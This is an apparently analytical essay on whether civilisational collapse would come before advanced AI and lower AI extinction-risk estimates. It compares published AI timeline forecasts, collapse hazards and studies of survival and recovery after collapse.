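Robin Hanson argues that falling birth rates will stall innovation, even without a disaster. Birth rates have fallen below replacement in most of the world, and the United Nations expects population to peak in the mid-2080s at a little over 10 billion. Hanson reasons that a shrinking population will innovate less and less because it has fewer people to invent things and to buy them. He expects the stall to last until insular groups with large families, such as the Amish, have grown to replace the rest. If advanced AI hasn't arrived before innovation stalls, it may not arrive for centuries.

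The economist Charles Jones has worked out a formal version of the idea, and a simple case shows how it behaves. Suppose that research effort is proportional to population, and that population shrinks by 1% a year after the peak. The total effort from then on, for ever, is

∫ e^(−0.01t) dt = 100 years of work at the peak rate.

So progress eventually runs out, but a lot of it is left. If the peak comes in 2085, research in 2100 still moves at 86% of its fastest pace. On this timetable, falling population does almost nothing to prevent advanced AI this century, and it matters mainly to people who think AI needs a very large amount of further research. The main objection is that the number of people working on AI can grow while population falls, because AI companies hire from other industries and countries. AI systems also do a growing share of the programming. In addition, a rich, ageing and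 peaceful world would not count as collapsed, although neither it nor a collapsed world would face a risk from advanced AI if nobody invented it.

### When advanced AI might arrive

No one regularly forecasts when AI will be able to kill everyone. The closest substitutes are forecasts of when AI will be able to do most of the work people do, and even these differ by decades.

The later dates come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In April and May 2026 its organisers asked for the chance that, before 2100, most of the panel's members would agree that AGI exists. The standard was demanding. A commercial system had to beat a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a human. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their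 AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave this an 80% chance. Assuming it does happen, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047. Once the 20% chance that it never happens this century is included, the experts' figures are 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065.

The panel may be underestimating the speed of AI progress. Its organisers also asked for a forecast of the longest software task, measured by the time it takes a human expert, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours. On 8 May, with the survey still open, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3.1 hours.

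Metaculus users expect AI sooner, though on easier tests. One of their forecasts is for when a single system will pass a short list of tests, including a school exam and an old video game. Metaculus calls such a system "weakly general" AI. The forecast date was April 2028 after about 1,700 people had contributed, and August 2028 in July 2026, after about 1,800 had. The forecast for a harder set of tests, which also requires a robot that can assemble a model car, was October 2032.

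The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, uses trends in AI companies to forecast the arrival of an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner dismiss its human programmers than give it up. In the group's 2026 update, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo found that several methods of estimating the date gave 2027 or early 2028. A colleague gave a 60% chance by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. All of these estimates assume that only technical difficulty slows the work. An automated coder might not be able to kill everyone, but the group expects AI to improve quickly after that point, because it would do much of the research needed to build its successors.

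A reasonable early date for AI that could cause extinction is 2030, and a reasonable late one is 2050 or 2065. People who give the early date often also claim that the danger would follow soon after the first very capable systems. Someone who doubts that claim could accept the AI Futures Project's date for the automated coder and still use 2050 as the date when AI could cause extinction.

### Early and late dates compared

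We can use these dates and hazards to calculate the chance that collapse comes first, assuming a 20% risk from AI and counting from the end of 2026. The hazard of 0.1% a year comes from the tournament, and the 0.4% comes from Metaculus. The third, 2% a year, is an illustrative figure for someone largely convinced by Kemp or the World3 modellers. At that rate, collapse by 2065 is slightly more likely than not.

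| Collapse hazard | Advanced AI in 2030 | Advanced AI in 2050 | Advanced AI in 2065 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.4% chance of collapse first; AI risk 19.9% | 2.4%; 19.5% | 3.8%; 19.2% |
| 0.4% a year | 1.6%; 19.7% | 9.2%; 18.2% | 14.4%; 17.1% |
| 2% a year | 7.7%; 18.5% | 38.1%; 12.4% | 54.2%; 9.2% |

The first column barely changes from top to bottom. If advanced AI arrives in 2030, even a hazard of 2% a year lowers the 20% by only 1.5 percentage points. For the chance of collapse before then to reach the base case's 10%, the hazard would have to be about 2.6% a year, more than six times the Metaculus figure and 26 times the tournament's.

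The tournament's hazard of 0.1% a year is too low to make a meaningful difference for any of the three dates. At that rate, the world would take 105 years to accumulate a 10% chance of collapse. At the Metaculus rate of 0.4%, it would take 26 years. The base case therefore assumes that the Metaculus figure is right, that advanced AI arrives in the early 2050s, and that every catastrophe killing a tenth of humanity would also stop AI development. If only half of those catastrophes would stop it, the chance of collapse by 2050 falls from 9.2% to 4.7%.

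Using the expert panel's full range of dates instead of its median changes the estimate little. If AGI arrives this century, the panel's forecasts give roughly equal chances of it arriving in 2034, 2045, 2057 or 2080. Averaged over those four dates, the chance that collapse comes first is 2.7% at the tournament's hazard rate and 10.4% at the Metaculus rate.

The possibility of collapse greatly reduces the estimated risk from AI only if the annual chance of collapse is high and AI arrives late. To halve the risk from an AI that arrives in 2065, the chance of collapse would have to be about 1.8% a year. Few of the forecasters in these surveys believe it is anywhere near that high, though a reader of Kemp might. Tournament participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high ones for nuclear weapons and disease. Someone who is very worried about AI is therefore likely to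 need a larger discount for collapse than the medians suggest, unless they also expect AI to arrive early, as the AI Futures Project does.

A constant hazard rate fits nuclear war better than it fits the collapse in World3, which happens at a roughly predictable time. Suppose someone gives a 30% chance to an industrial decline that stops work on AI by 2040, and ignores every other cause of collapse. If advanced AI would arrive in 2030, before the decline has gone far, their estimate of extinction risk stays at about 20%. If it would arrive in 2050, the estimate falls to 14%. The size of the reduction therefore depends almost entirely on whether AI would arrive before or after the 2030s, and there are forecasts for both.

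## Which published AI estimates already allow for collapse?

The base case starts from a 20% risk that assumes no earlier collapse, and the discount for collapse brings it down to 18%. A published estimate may already include such a discount, in which case applying another would count the chance of collapse twice. To find out, we have to know what the forecasters were assuming, and people often leave that out when they quote the estimate.

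AI Impacts, a research project, has run four large surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which 2,778 people answered. The full questionnaire from the 2022 round is public as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) give their own probabilities, rather than survey results, for the events that might hold AI back, including war and pandemics. The table lists these sources alongside forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and the AI Futures Project.

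| Estimate | What forecasters had to assume | Result | Allows for an earlier collapse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: machines outperform humans at every task | Science continues without major disruption | 50% by 2047 | No |
| Same survey: machines can do every occupation | Nothing | 50% by 2116 | Yes |
| Same survey: the long-run effect of such machines is extremely bad | The machines will exist at some point | Median 5% | Only as a delay |
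| Same survey: AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment | Nothing | Median 5% or 10%, depending on wording | Yes |
| 2022 tournament: AI causes extinction by 2100 | Nothing | Superforecasters 0.38%, experts 3% | Yes |
| Survey after the tournament: the same risk | AGI arrives by 2070 | Superforecasters 1%, experts 6% | Only after AGI |
| 2023 project: AI causes existential catastrophe by 2100 | Nothing | Concerned 20%, sceptics 0.12% | Yes |
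| Expert panel: most members agree before 2100 that AGI exists | Nothing | 80% | Yes |
| Expert panel: when that happens | It happens before 2100 | Median 2050 | No |
| Expert panel: AI kills over 10% of people by 2100 | Slow, or rapid, AI progress to 2030 | 2%, or 10% | Mainly after 2030 |
| AI Futures Project: automated coder | Only technical difficulty slows the work | 2027 or early 2028 by several methods | No |
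| Allyn-Feuer and Sanders: transformative AGI by 2043 | Nothing | 0.4% | Yes, explicitly |

A "yes" means that nothing in the question rules out an earlier collapse. Whether the forecasters thought about one is harder to know.

### The assumption behind the 2047 date

The AI Impacts survey begins with "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI), which exists once unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents must assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". In the 2022 questionnaire, this instruction appears above both versions of the HLMI question, one asking for years and the other for probabilities, but not with the questions on occupations or extinction. It opens with "For the purposes of this question", so respondents had no reason to apply it to other questions. Grace and colleagues confirm that in 2023,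 too, only the HLMI questions included it.

The newest round, which AI Impacts announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, probably kept the instruction, since Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the questions have stayed almost identical every year. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, respondents in December 2024 gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2042 and of full automation by 2098.

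Dropping the assumption changes little if collapse is the only disruption that matters. At the Metaculus rate of 0.4% a year, collapse has a 9% chance of happening between the 2023 survey and 2047. By the upper bound derived earlier, allowing for it lowers the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 to about 45% at the lowest. But the instruction also excludes other major disruptions to science, which would probably include a war over Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips, and might include a long depression.

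The assumption is easily left out when the estimate is cited. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, gives the 2047 date in its summary without the assumption. It then describes full automation of labour as a test of economic deployment as well as capability, although AI Impacts told respondents to think about feasibility and ignore adoption. Grace and colleagues suspect that some respondents misread the question in the same way.

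The date for full automation of occupations is 69 years later than the HLMI date, which is odd because machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues mention expected disruption to science as one conceivable reason, but it can hardly be the main one. Respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance by 2027 and 50% by 2047, which suggests perhaps 30% by 2037, but they gave full automation only 10% by 2037. To explain that difference, disruption would have to prevent two-thirds of the cases in which the machines would otherwise have arrived by then. By the same upper bound, disruption would need at least a two-in-three chance of happening before the machines arrived. Over the 14 years to 2037, that is about 8% a year, some twenty times the Metaculus rate for collapse.

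The order of the questions looks like a better explanation. Before asking about full automation, AI Impacts asks about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then asks respondents to name a job that machines will take over last. Thinking about particular jobs may make full automation seem harder. Even within the HLMI question, respondents who gave probabilities for set years put the even-odds date 34 years away, while those who gave years for set probabilities put it 17 years away, a larger gap than any plausible allowance for collapse would produce.

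### Do respondents notice the conditions?

Near the end of the survey, AI Impacts asks how likely AI is to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In 2023 each respondent saw one of three versions, chosen at random:

- future AI advances cause it (median 5%, mean 16.2%);
- human inability to control future AI systems causes it (median 10%, mean 19.4%);
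- future AI advances cause it within the next 100 years (median 5%, mean 14.4%).

All three are unconditional. Portfolio reports that the median for the first version rose to 10% in the December 2024 round, when the mean was 18.3%.

AI Impacts also asks a conditional question, in which respondents assume that HLMI will exist and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". This assumption should raise the estimated risk, since it excludes every future in which nobody builds HLMI. "Extremely bad" is also a wider category than extinction and disempowerment. Yet its mean probability was 9%, lower than in any of the unconditional versions. Different samples can't explain this, because nearly all respondents answered a question of each type, according to Grace's FAQ. More likely, people assign a lower probability to the worst outcome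 when they have to divide 100% among five outcomes than when they estimate a single probability.

The unconditional answers aren't fully consistent either. Losing control of AI systems is only one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the second version should get a lower figure than the first, but its median was twice as high.

The 5% is worded as an unconditional estimate, but probably some respondents considered collapse and most did not. Respondents who overlook a condition stated in the question are unlikely to have carefully allowed for a collapse it didn't mention. In the base case, collapse lowers the AI figure by a tenth, whereas a small change in the question's wording doubled the median.

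### The tournament's extinction forecasts

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament also let forecasters consider any future. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says forecasters estimated the likelihood that each cause would be responsible for human extinction by various dates. The tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing extinction by 2100, and the median expert gave it 3%.

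If all the forecasters allowed for collapse, as the wording permits, we can estimate what they would have said had they considered collapse impossible. They put the chance of a catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 7% and 8% by 2100. Even if every such catastrophe were a collapse and came before AI could do its damage, their AI estimates would rise only to 0.41% and 3.3%.

A survey after the tournament asked participants about AI extinction again, this time also on the assumption that AGI arrives by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%. It is tempting to read these jumps as the size of the discount for collapse, because the assumption removes the futures in which a collapse prevents AGI. But it removes all the other futures without AGI as well. If AI can cause extinction by 2100 only where AGI has arrived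 by 2070, then

P(AGI by 2070) = P(extinction by AI) / P(extinction by AI | AGI by 2070),

which is 0.225/1 = 22.5% for the superforecasters and 2/6 = 33% for the experts. (Dividing one median by another gives only a rough answer.) For the superforecasters, that leaves 77.5% for every reason AGI might not arrive in time. Researchers might find it too difficult or too expensive, governments might forbid it, or it might turn up in 2080. At the tournament's rate of 0.1% a year, collapse before 2070 accounts for less than 5 of those 77.5 percentage points.

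The forecasters' written rationales fit this reading. The institute's published summary of the teams' rationales does not list an earlier collapse among the main arguments about AI risk. Some forecasters may have allowed for one without saying so, and an adjustment of a few per cent would hardly have been worth mentioning when the two sides' estimates differed by a factor of eight.

### Forecasts that fix part of the future

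The expert panel's 80% chance of AGI before 2100 leaves 20% for collapse and any other reason AGI might not arrive by then. The panel's median date of 2050 is conditional on AGI arriving, so it excludes futures in which collapse prevents it.

Dates of this second kind are biased slightly early. A collapse has much more time to stop a project that would have finished in 2080 than one that would have finished in 2034, so a smaller share of the later projects finish and are counted. At the Metaculus rate, this makes the average date about a year earlier than it would be if collapse were impossible.

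The panel estimated the risk of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity under two scenarios. In the slow one, AI by 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert put the risk by 2100 at 2% in the slow scenario and 10% in the rapid one. A collapse before 2030 is hard to reconcile with the rapid scenario, but one in 2050 is not, so the 10% is conditional on civilisation not collapsing before 2030 but already allows for a later collapse. The median for a catastrophe from any cause in the rapid scenario was 15%, which leaves about 5% for everything except AI. If those other disasters strike independently of AI, ruling them out could raise the 10% to about 10.5% at most.

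The AI Futures Project's dates for an automated coder are all conditional on no interruption to AI development. They rest largely on the trend in METR's time horizon, the length of software task that AI systems can complete. In the 2026 update, Kokotajlo put the doubling time at four months and a colleague put it at 4.5 months. Both had previously used 5.5 months. All the data for this trend come from years with uninterrupted supplies of power and chips. An unconditional date would need a separate adjustment for the chance of an interruption, though the adjustment is tiny for a date as early as 2030.

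### Ten factors that multiply to 0.4%

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders include interruptions in their forecast. They entered a contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy, whose judges put the chance of AGI by 2043 at between about 10% and 45%. They define "transformative AGI" as AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less and is already deployed at scale. They split this into ten requirements and estimated the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones had been met.

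| Requirement, by 2043 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers find the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGI can learn faster than humans do | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs under $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% |
| Industry builds cheap, good robots in quantity | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and power grows enormously | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation does not derail it | 70% | 0.74% |
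| AI itself does not cause a delay, for example by warning people to slow down | 90% | 0.67% |
| War does not derail it | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics do not derail it | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions do not derail it | 95% | 0.40% |

The last three multiply to about 60%, which leaves a 40% chance that war, disease or depression derails the work within 20 years. Spread evenly, that is 2.6% a year, more than six times the rate from Metaculus. But the two figures measure different things, because Allyn-Feuer and Sanders count anything that pushes AGI past 2043 as a derailment. Their largest worry is a Chinese invasion of Taiwan, after which sanctions alone could stop most of the world's production of AI chips. Their figure for depressions multiplies a 10% chance of one within 20 years by a 50% chance that it would delay AGI past 2043. Civilisation would survive most of these events, and AGI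 might arrive in 2048 instead, so the 40% can't be used as a probability of collapse.

The estimate is low mainly because of the five technical requirements, which alone bring it down to 1.1%. Without the last three rows, the total would still be only 0.67%.

The standard objection to this way of forecasting is that people who multiply a long list of probabilities rarely adjust the later ones enough, given that the earlier steps succeeded. This error is often called the multiple-stage fallacy. In a world that already has the algorithms and the fast learning, AI has gone better than expected and investors would be investing heavily in chip factories, so the fifth requirement should look much easier to meet than it does from today. If two steps each have a 50% chance and always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50%, but treating them as independent gives 25%. Over ten steps, the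 error can become very large. The ten probabilities in the table have a geometric mean of 58%, and it would have to be about 79% for their product to reach 10%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders anticipated this objection. They concede that any framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but reply that their numbers are conditional. They assume that a world on its way to AGI builds chip factories and power plants far faster than today's and has much cheaper chips. They add that conditioning can also lower the odds, because governments that saw AGI coming would be more likely to regulate it, and a country that expected to lose its export markets and military standing might start a war. They put the risk of an engineered pandemic higher in such a world and the risk of a natural one lower.

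This answers the charge that they forgot to condition their estimates, but whether they conditioned enough has to be judged for each number. The derailment rows also have a timing problem. The depression figure covers all 20 years to 2043, but a depression in 2042 could not derail an AGI that companies had deployed in 2038. The competing-risks formula removes this overlap, and correcting for it would raise the 60% somewhat.

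The estimates for the technical factors have held up less well. METR's May 2026 result of 3.1 hours on software tasks is relevant to the first two requirements but doesn't settle them, because most human work is not software. It is weaker evidence about the cost of doing all human work, and is no evidence about robots. Setting the first two requirements to 100% raises the total from 0.4% to 1.7%, and also raising the cost requirement from 16% to 80% gives 8.3%.

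Other forecasters now disagree with the paper by a wide margin. The date by which AI researchers give HLMI a 50% chance moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2042 in the latest one. HLMI roughly matches the paper's first four requirements combined, which Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 2.3% chance. The expert panel's dates imply roughly a 27% chance of AGI by 2043, though its definition leaves out physical work and allows costs up to five times a human's. Nearly all of this disagreement is about technology. Multiplying the researchers' 50% by the paper's 60% chance of avoiding war, disease and depression still gives 30%.

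The higher the technical factors, the more percentage points the derailments take off the total. If all five technical requirements were certain, the total would be 38%, or 63% without the last three rows.

Even if 0.4% were right, it would not be the chance of getting AI that can kill everyone. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders distinguish two kinds of danger in their paper. One comes from AI doing ordinary work in bulk, which requires cheap and widespread systems. The other comes from a single exceptional feat, such as designing a lethal virus, which depends little on the hourly cost or the supply of robots. They took the contest to be about the first kind.

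### Discounting twice, and not at all

Multiplying an unconditional estimate by the chance of avoiding collapse counts the same collapse twice. People are most likely to do this when they build an estimate in steps. Suppose someone gives AGI a 25% chance of causing extinction if it arrives, and takes the panel's 80% as the chance that it arrives. The product is 20%, the same figure as in the base case, but it already allows for collapse, because the panel's 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive includes the futures in which collapse prevents it. Multiplying by 0.9 to allow for collapse gives 18%, which is two percentage points too low. The mistake would be proportionally larger with Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's estimate, because applying their 60% a second time turns 0.4% into 0.24%.

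The opposite error is to treat a conditional estimate as if it covered every future. Someone might multiply the 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 by a 10% risk of extinction from it, and conclude that there is a 5% chance of extinction from machines built by that date. At the Metaculus rate of collapse, the unconditional figure could be as low as 4.5%. The error is easier to see when people add risks. In the base case, adding 20% for AI to 10% for collapse gives 30%, but the correct total is 28%.

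It is less clear whether figures such as the tournament's 3% already allow for collapse. The question let experts take collapse into account, but nobody knows how many did. If none did, the corrected figure would be about 2.8%. It is better to leave the 3% unadjusted, since the possible error is small and a discount would count collapse twice for every expert who had already allowed for it.

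## Would collapse prevent an AI catastrophe or postpone it?

Most forecasts of AI risk have a deadline, such as 2100 in the 2022 tournament, but an all-time estimate counts an AI catastrophe whenever it happens. The 2023 AI Impacts survey included questions of both kinds.

The effect of a collapse on estimated AI risk depends on whether the estimate has a deadline. Suppose people would otherwise build advanced AI in 2060, but a nuclear war in 2040 destroys industry and delays it until 2260. The war prevents an AI catastrophe before 2100 but doesn't lower the all-time risk, because the same danger arrives 200 years later. The 18% in the base case is therefore an estimate with a deadline, and would be right for all time only if no collapsed civilisation ever recovered.

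The deadline figure is enough for someone who cares mainly about people alive today, since those people will all be dead long before 2260. Someone who cares as much about people born in the distant future needs the all-time figure, which depends on how likely recovery is. *Modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, a post proposing research on that likelihood, reports that some people put preventing collapse near the top of their priorities, while others would give it little attention even if it were fairly likely, because they expect humanity to recover.

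### Would anyone survive?

Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*, used three hypothetical catastrophes to examine whether humanity would die out within about a generation of a collapse. She defines collapse as nearly all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport, communications and government failing at once for more than six months. She relied on expert interviews, published sources and rough arithmetic, spent ten hours or less on each part of the question, and calls the result a first step.

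| Catastrophe | Share killed | Initial survivors | Other damage | Extinction is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | 50% | 4 billion | None | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| Nuclear war followed by nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | "very unlikely" |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | Wrecked infrastructure, severe cooling | "fairly unlikely" |

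Rodriguez doubts that the pandemic would cause a collapse everywhere. If it did, the food and other goods left in shops and warehouses would support billions of people for a year at most. She expects that violent competition would then reduce the 4 billion survivors to between 10 million and 100 million, who could live on the remaining supplies for one to ten years while they learned to farm, hunt and fish. Between 1 and 2 billion people already farm for subsistence, so many survivors would already know how to farm.

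One commenter on Rodriguez's post thought this far too gloomy, because half as many people would need half as much food and could keep the best half of the farms, oil wells and power stations running. Another, who also didn't expect extinction, replied that workers might not turn up at a power station during a plague that was killing half the population, so the systems could fail without any physical damage.

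Rodriguez assumes the nuclear winter would cool the Northern Hemisphere by 10–30°C and the Southern by 5–10°C. People could probably still farm in parts of Australia and New Zealand, and the climate would begin to return to normal within ten years. She also cites an older study's estimate that a 10,000-megaton war would leave lethal fallout over 30% of the Northern Hemisphere's land. Scaling this down to today's 2,500 megatons gives 7.5%. She guesses that between hundreds of thousands and hundreds of millions of people would survive the famine and fighting.

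If only 800,000 people survived, they might be too scattered to have children with anyone outside their own band. Rodriguez estimates that a population needs at least 100 to 1,000 people to have enough genetic diversity to repopulate the Earth. If the survivors lived in evenly spaced bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. But she expects bands to meet at rivers, along roads and in abandoned cities. There would be so few survivors that most food would spoil before they could eat it. Droughts, storms and disease might then cut their numbers to tens of thousands.

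A simple formula explains much of her confidence. If each of n separate groups dies out with probability p, and their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is p^n. For the 800,000 survivors this gives:

- 800 groups of 1,000, each with a 99% chance of dying out: 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000;
- 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 99% chance: 45%;
- 80 groups of 10,000, each with a 90% chance, the highest Rodriguez finds believable: about 1 in 5,000;
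- 8 groups of 100,000, each with an 80% chance: 17%.

These numbers rely heavily on the assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others'. If there is a 5% chance that a single cause, such as a persistent engineered disease, kills every group, extinction is at least 5% likely however many groups there are. Rodriguez acknowledges that shared dangers would raise her figures. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not only when the initial catastrophe leaves somewhere between 8,000 and 80,000 people alive.

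The study's nuclear case also assumes arsenals of roughly today's size. One commenter expected most of the extinction risk from war to come in a future with millions of nuclear weapons and billions of drones built to hunt people down. The study is therefore better evidence about a collapse in the 2030s than about one in the 2080s.

### How long would recovery take?

The survivors' descendants would still have to rebuild. In a companion study, *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause technological stagnation* (2022), Rodriguez considered a pessimistic starting point in which people have gone back to hunting and gathering. She wrote the draft in 2019 and 2020 and posted it later, warning that parts of it were probably substantially wrong.

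She expects farming to return quickly if the climate is suitable, because people in several parts of the world invented it independently after the last glacial period ended about 11,700 years ago. The return of industry is harder to judge because there has been only one industrial revolution. Some historians think the Roman Empire and Song China came close to industrialising, while others think eighteenth-century Britain had a rare combination of cheap coal, high wages and a culture of invention.

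Rodriguez assumed that the wait between farming and industry had the same chance of ending in any year. If half of all re-run histories would have industrialised by now, the average wait is about 10,000 years. If Britain was lucky and only one history in ten would have industrialised by now, the average is about 90,000 years. She then estimated how much faster people would industrialise the second time, with ruins and libraries to learn from.

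| Influence on recovery | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover machines and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Surviving knowledge | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions and values | 5 to 10 times |
| Hostility to technology | 0.9 to 1 times |

Multiplied together, these influences make recovery about 3 to 90 times as fast as the original process. That gives 100 to 3,700 years if Britain's timing was typical, and 1,000 to 33,000 years if it was lucky. Most of the speed comes from institutions and values, the influence she is least sure about. Without it, the range for typical timing becomes roughly 1,100 to 18,000 years.

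Rodriguez used these times to estimate the chance of recovery, by asking how likely a natural disaster would be to kill everyone first. The survival of the genus *Homo* so far suggests an annual risk below 1 in 870,000, which makes recovery 97% to 99.99% likely. With a much more cautious limit of 1 in 14,000, based on the shorter record of *Homo sapiens*, the chance could be as low as 32%.

The 97% figure is less reliable than it looks because it assumes that people who survive long enough will eventually industrialise, and a permanent obstacle would invalidate the calculation. By the time Rodriguez posted the draft, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely than she had before, mainly because extreme global warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

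In *How long until recovery after collapse*, Jehn (2024) estimated recovery time more directly from the historical record. The Near East took about 2,000 years to go from the first attempts at farming to established agriculture. Regional histories suggest another 2,500 years to reach a complex pre-industrial society, and industrialisation took about 500 more. The total is 5,000 years, with a range of 3,400 to 8,500. China moved most of its workforce off the land in 50 years, but it could borrow technology from countries that had already industrialised. Jehn thinks a return to pre-industrial society is likely if the environment is in reasonable shape, and is unsure about anything beyond that.

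Recovery could be much faster if society doesn't fall so far. Ladish (2020), in *Update on civilizational collapse research*, expected it to take between a few decades and a couple of hundred years, and thought that government action would help far more than archives of useful information. One commenter on Rodriguez's second study guessed that even hunter-gatherers would recover in 200 years, taking about a century to reach the level of ancient Athens and another to copy the machines they found. On this view, invention took most of the time the first time around, and survivors would already know that aeroplanes, for example, are possible.

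The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic about recovery in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). The video channel A Happier World recounts two of his examples in its summary of his chapter on collapse. The Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans but did little to hold back the continent's technology. The atomic bomb damaged or destroyed 90% of Hiroshima's buildings, yet some trains were running within days and the population recovered within a decade. Even if 99% of people died, the remaining 80 million would be about as many as lived in 2500 BC, and they would have modern tools and books.

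These examples are weaker evidence about a worldwide collapse. The rest of Japan could send food and engineers to Hiroshima, and medieval Europe didn't depend on a power grid. The city of Rome, which lost its empire as well as its people, didn't regain its ancient population until the 1930s.

Nearly all of these recoveries would finish after 2100, so they barely affect forecasts with that deadline. The 18% would rise to only about 18.5% if 90% of collapsed civilisations recovered, a quarter of those built advanced AI before 2100, and that AI were as dangerous as it would have been without the collapse.

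### Coal, lost skills and repeated collapse

MacAskill's chapter stresses the shortage of accessible coal more than any other obstacle to recovery. Industrial countries have already burned much of the most accessible coal, and 80 million people without modern mining equipment might struggle to industrialise on what is left. One reader of the book recalled MacAskill's rough odds of recovery as 95% with accessible coal and 90% without it. Lewis Dartnell, who wrote a book on rebuilding civilisation from scratch and supervised Rodriguez's work, thinks an industrial revolution without coal would be very difficult at best.

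Rodriguez is less concerned. In 2018 a single surface mine in the United States produced about 100 million tons of coal, twice as much as all of Great Britain produced in 1850. Survivors could also make charcoal from wood and generate electricity with windmills and water wheels. A commenter replied that expensive energy and minerals might keep a society poor indefinitely rather than just slow its recovery. If the economy never grew faster than the population, every gain would go to feeding more people, leaving nothing to spare for machines.

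People can also forget how to do things. The inhabitants of one group of islands in Vanuatu lost the ability to build seaworthy canoes and were stranded for generations. Europeans mostly lost the ability to build with concrete and didn't recover it until 1824, even though the Pantheon was still standing in Rome. Rodriguez answers that survivors would have books. The world has 2.6 million libraries, including about 80,000 in countries that have very dry regions and would probably stay out of a nuclear war. Books help less with skills that people learn by working alongside an expert, and small populations lose those skills fastest because few pupils surpass their teachers. Making computer chips probably depends on such skills much more than making a plough does.

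Toby Ord expects rebuilding civilisation to be easier and faster than building it was the first time. A critic answered that old blueprints would help people only up to the level the old civilisation had reached, and that many designs depend on materials, such as cheap plastics, that might no longer be available. The objection matters for AI because the estimates above generally stop at about today's level of technology, and building an AI that could kill everyone may require more advanced technology.

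Civilisation might also collapse more than once. *Modelling civilisation beyond a catastrophe* treats history as stages, with probabilities of moving between them. Misaligned AI is one of the dangers of the "time of perils", when people can destroy their civilisation but haven't yet settled other planets. The simplest version of the model gives every civilisation the same prospects, while another makes them worse with each collapse, because one restart might use up the remaining useful coal and the second or third might run short of phosphorus for fertiliser.

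*Fruit picking as an existential risk* argues on similar grounds that people should ask whether humanity eventually spreads to other stars, not just whether it recovers. A commenter objected that depleted resources make rebuilding harder but needn't hold back a civilisation that has already rebuilt. Depletion lowers the estimated risk from AI, since people who can't rebuild industry can't build advanced AI, though never rebuilding would itself be a permanent disaster.

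*Irrecoverable collapse* describes that disaster as one after which neither population nor technology ever returns to its old level, and questions the common assumption that humanity would recover from losing 99% of its people. Haydn Belfield, who wrote a chapter on collapse and recovery for *How Worlds Collapse*, thinks that extinction after a collapse and a collapse without recovery are both unlikely, though he rules out neither. He considers it more important to ask which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world.

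### A model of collapse and recovery

Ord has said that his estimates for many risks, including nuclear war and supervolcanoes, used a working assumption that collapse was about ten times as likely as direct extinction and that the chance of recovery was 90%. If direct extinction has probability x, collapse has probability 10x, and a tenth of collapses are permanent, which adds another x. Allowing for collapse therefore roughly doubles the existential risk from each of these causes.

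Applying this to Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 existential risk from nuclear war over the next century gives a 0.05% chance of direct extinction and a 0.5% chance of collapse. One commenter was surprised, having put direct extinction from nuclear war hundreds of thousands of times lower. The 0.5% is an eighth of the 4% chance that the tournament's superforecasters gave to a nuclear war killing a tenth of humanity by 2100. Ord apparently means a much deeper collapse than most of those that could make up the base case's 10% chance of collapse. People should recover more easily from shallower collapses, so a 90% chance of recovery may be too low for the base case.

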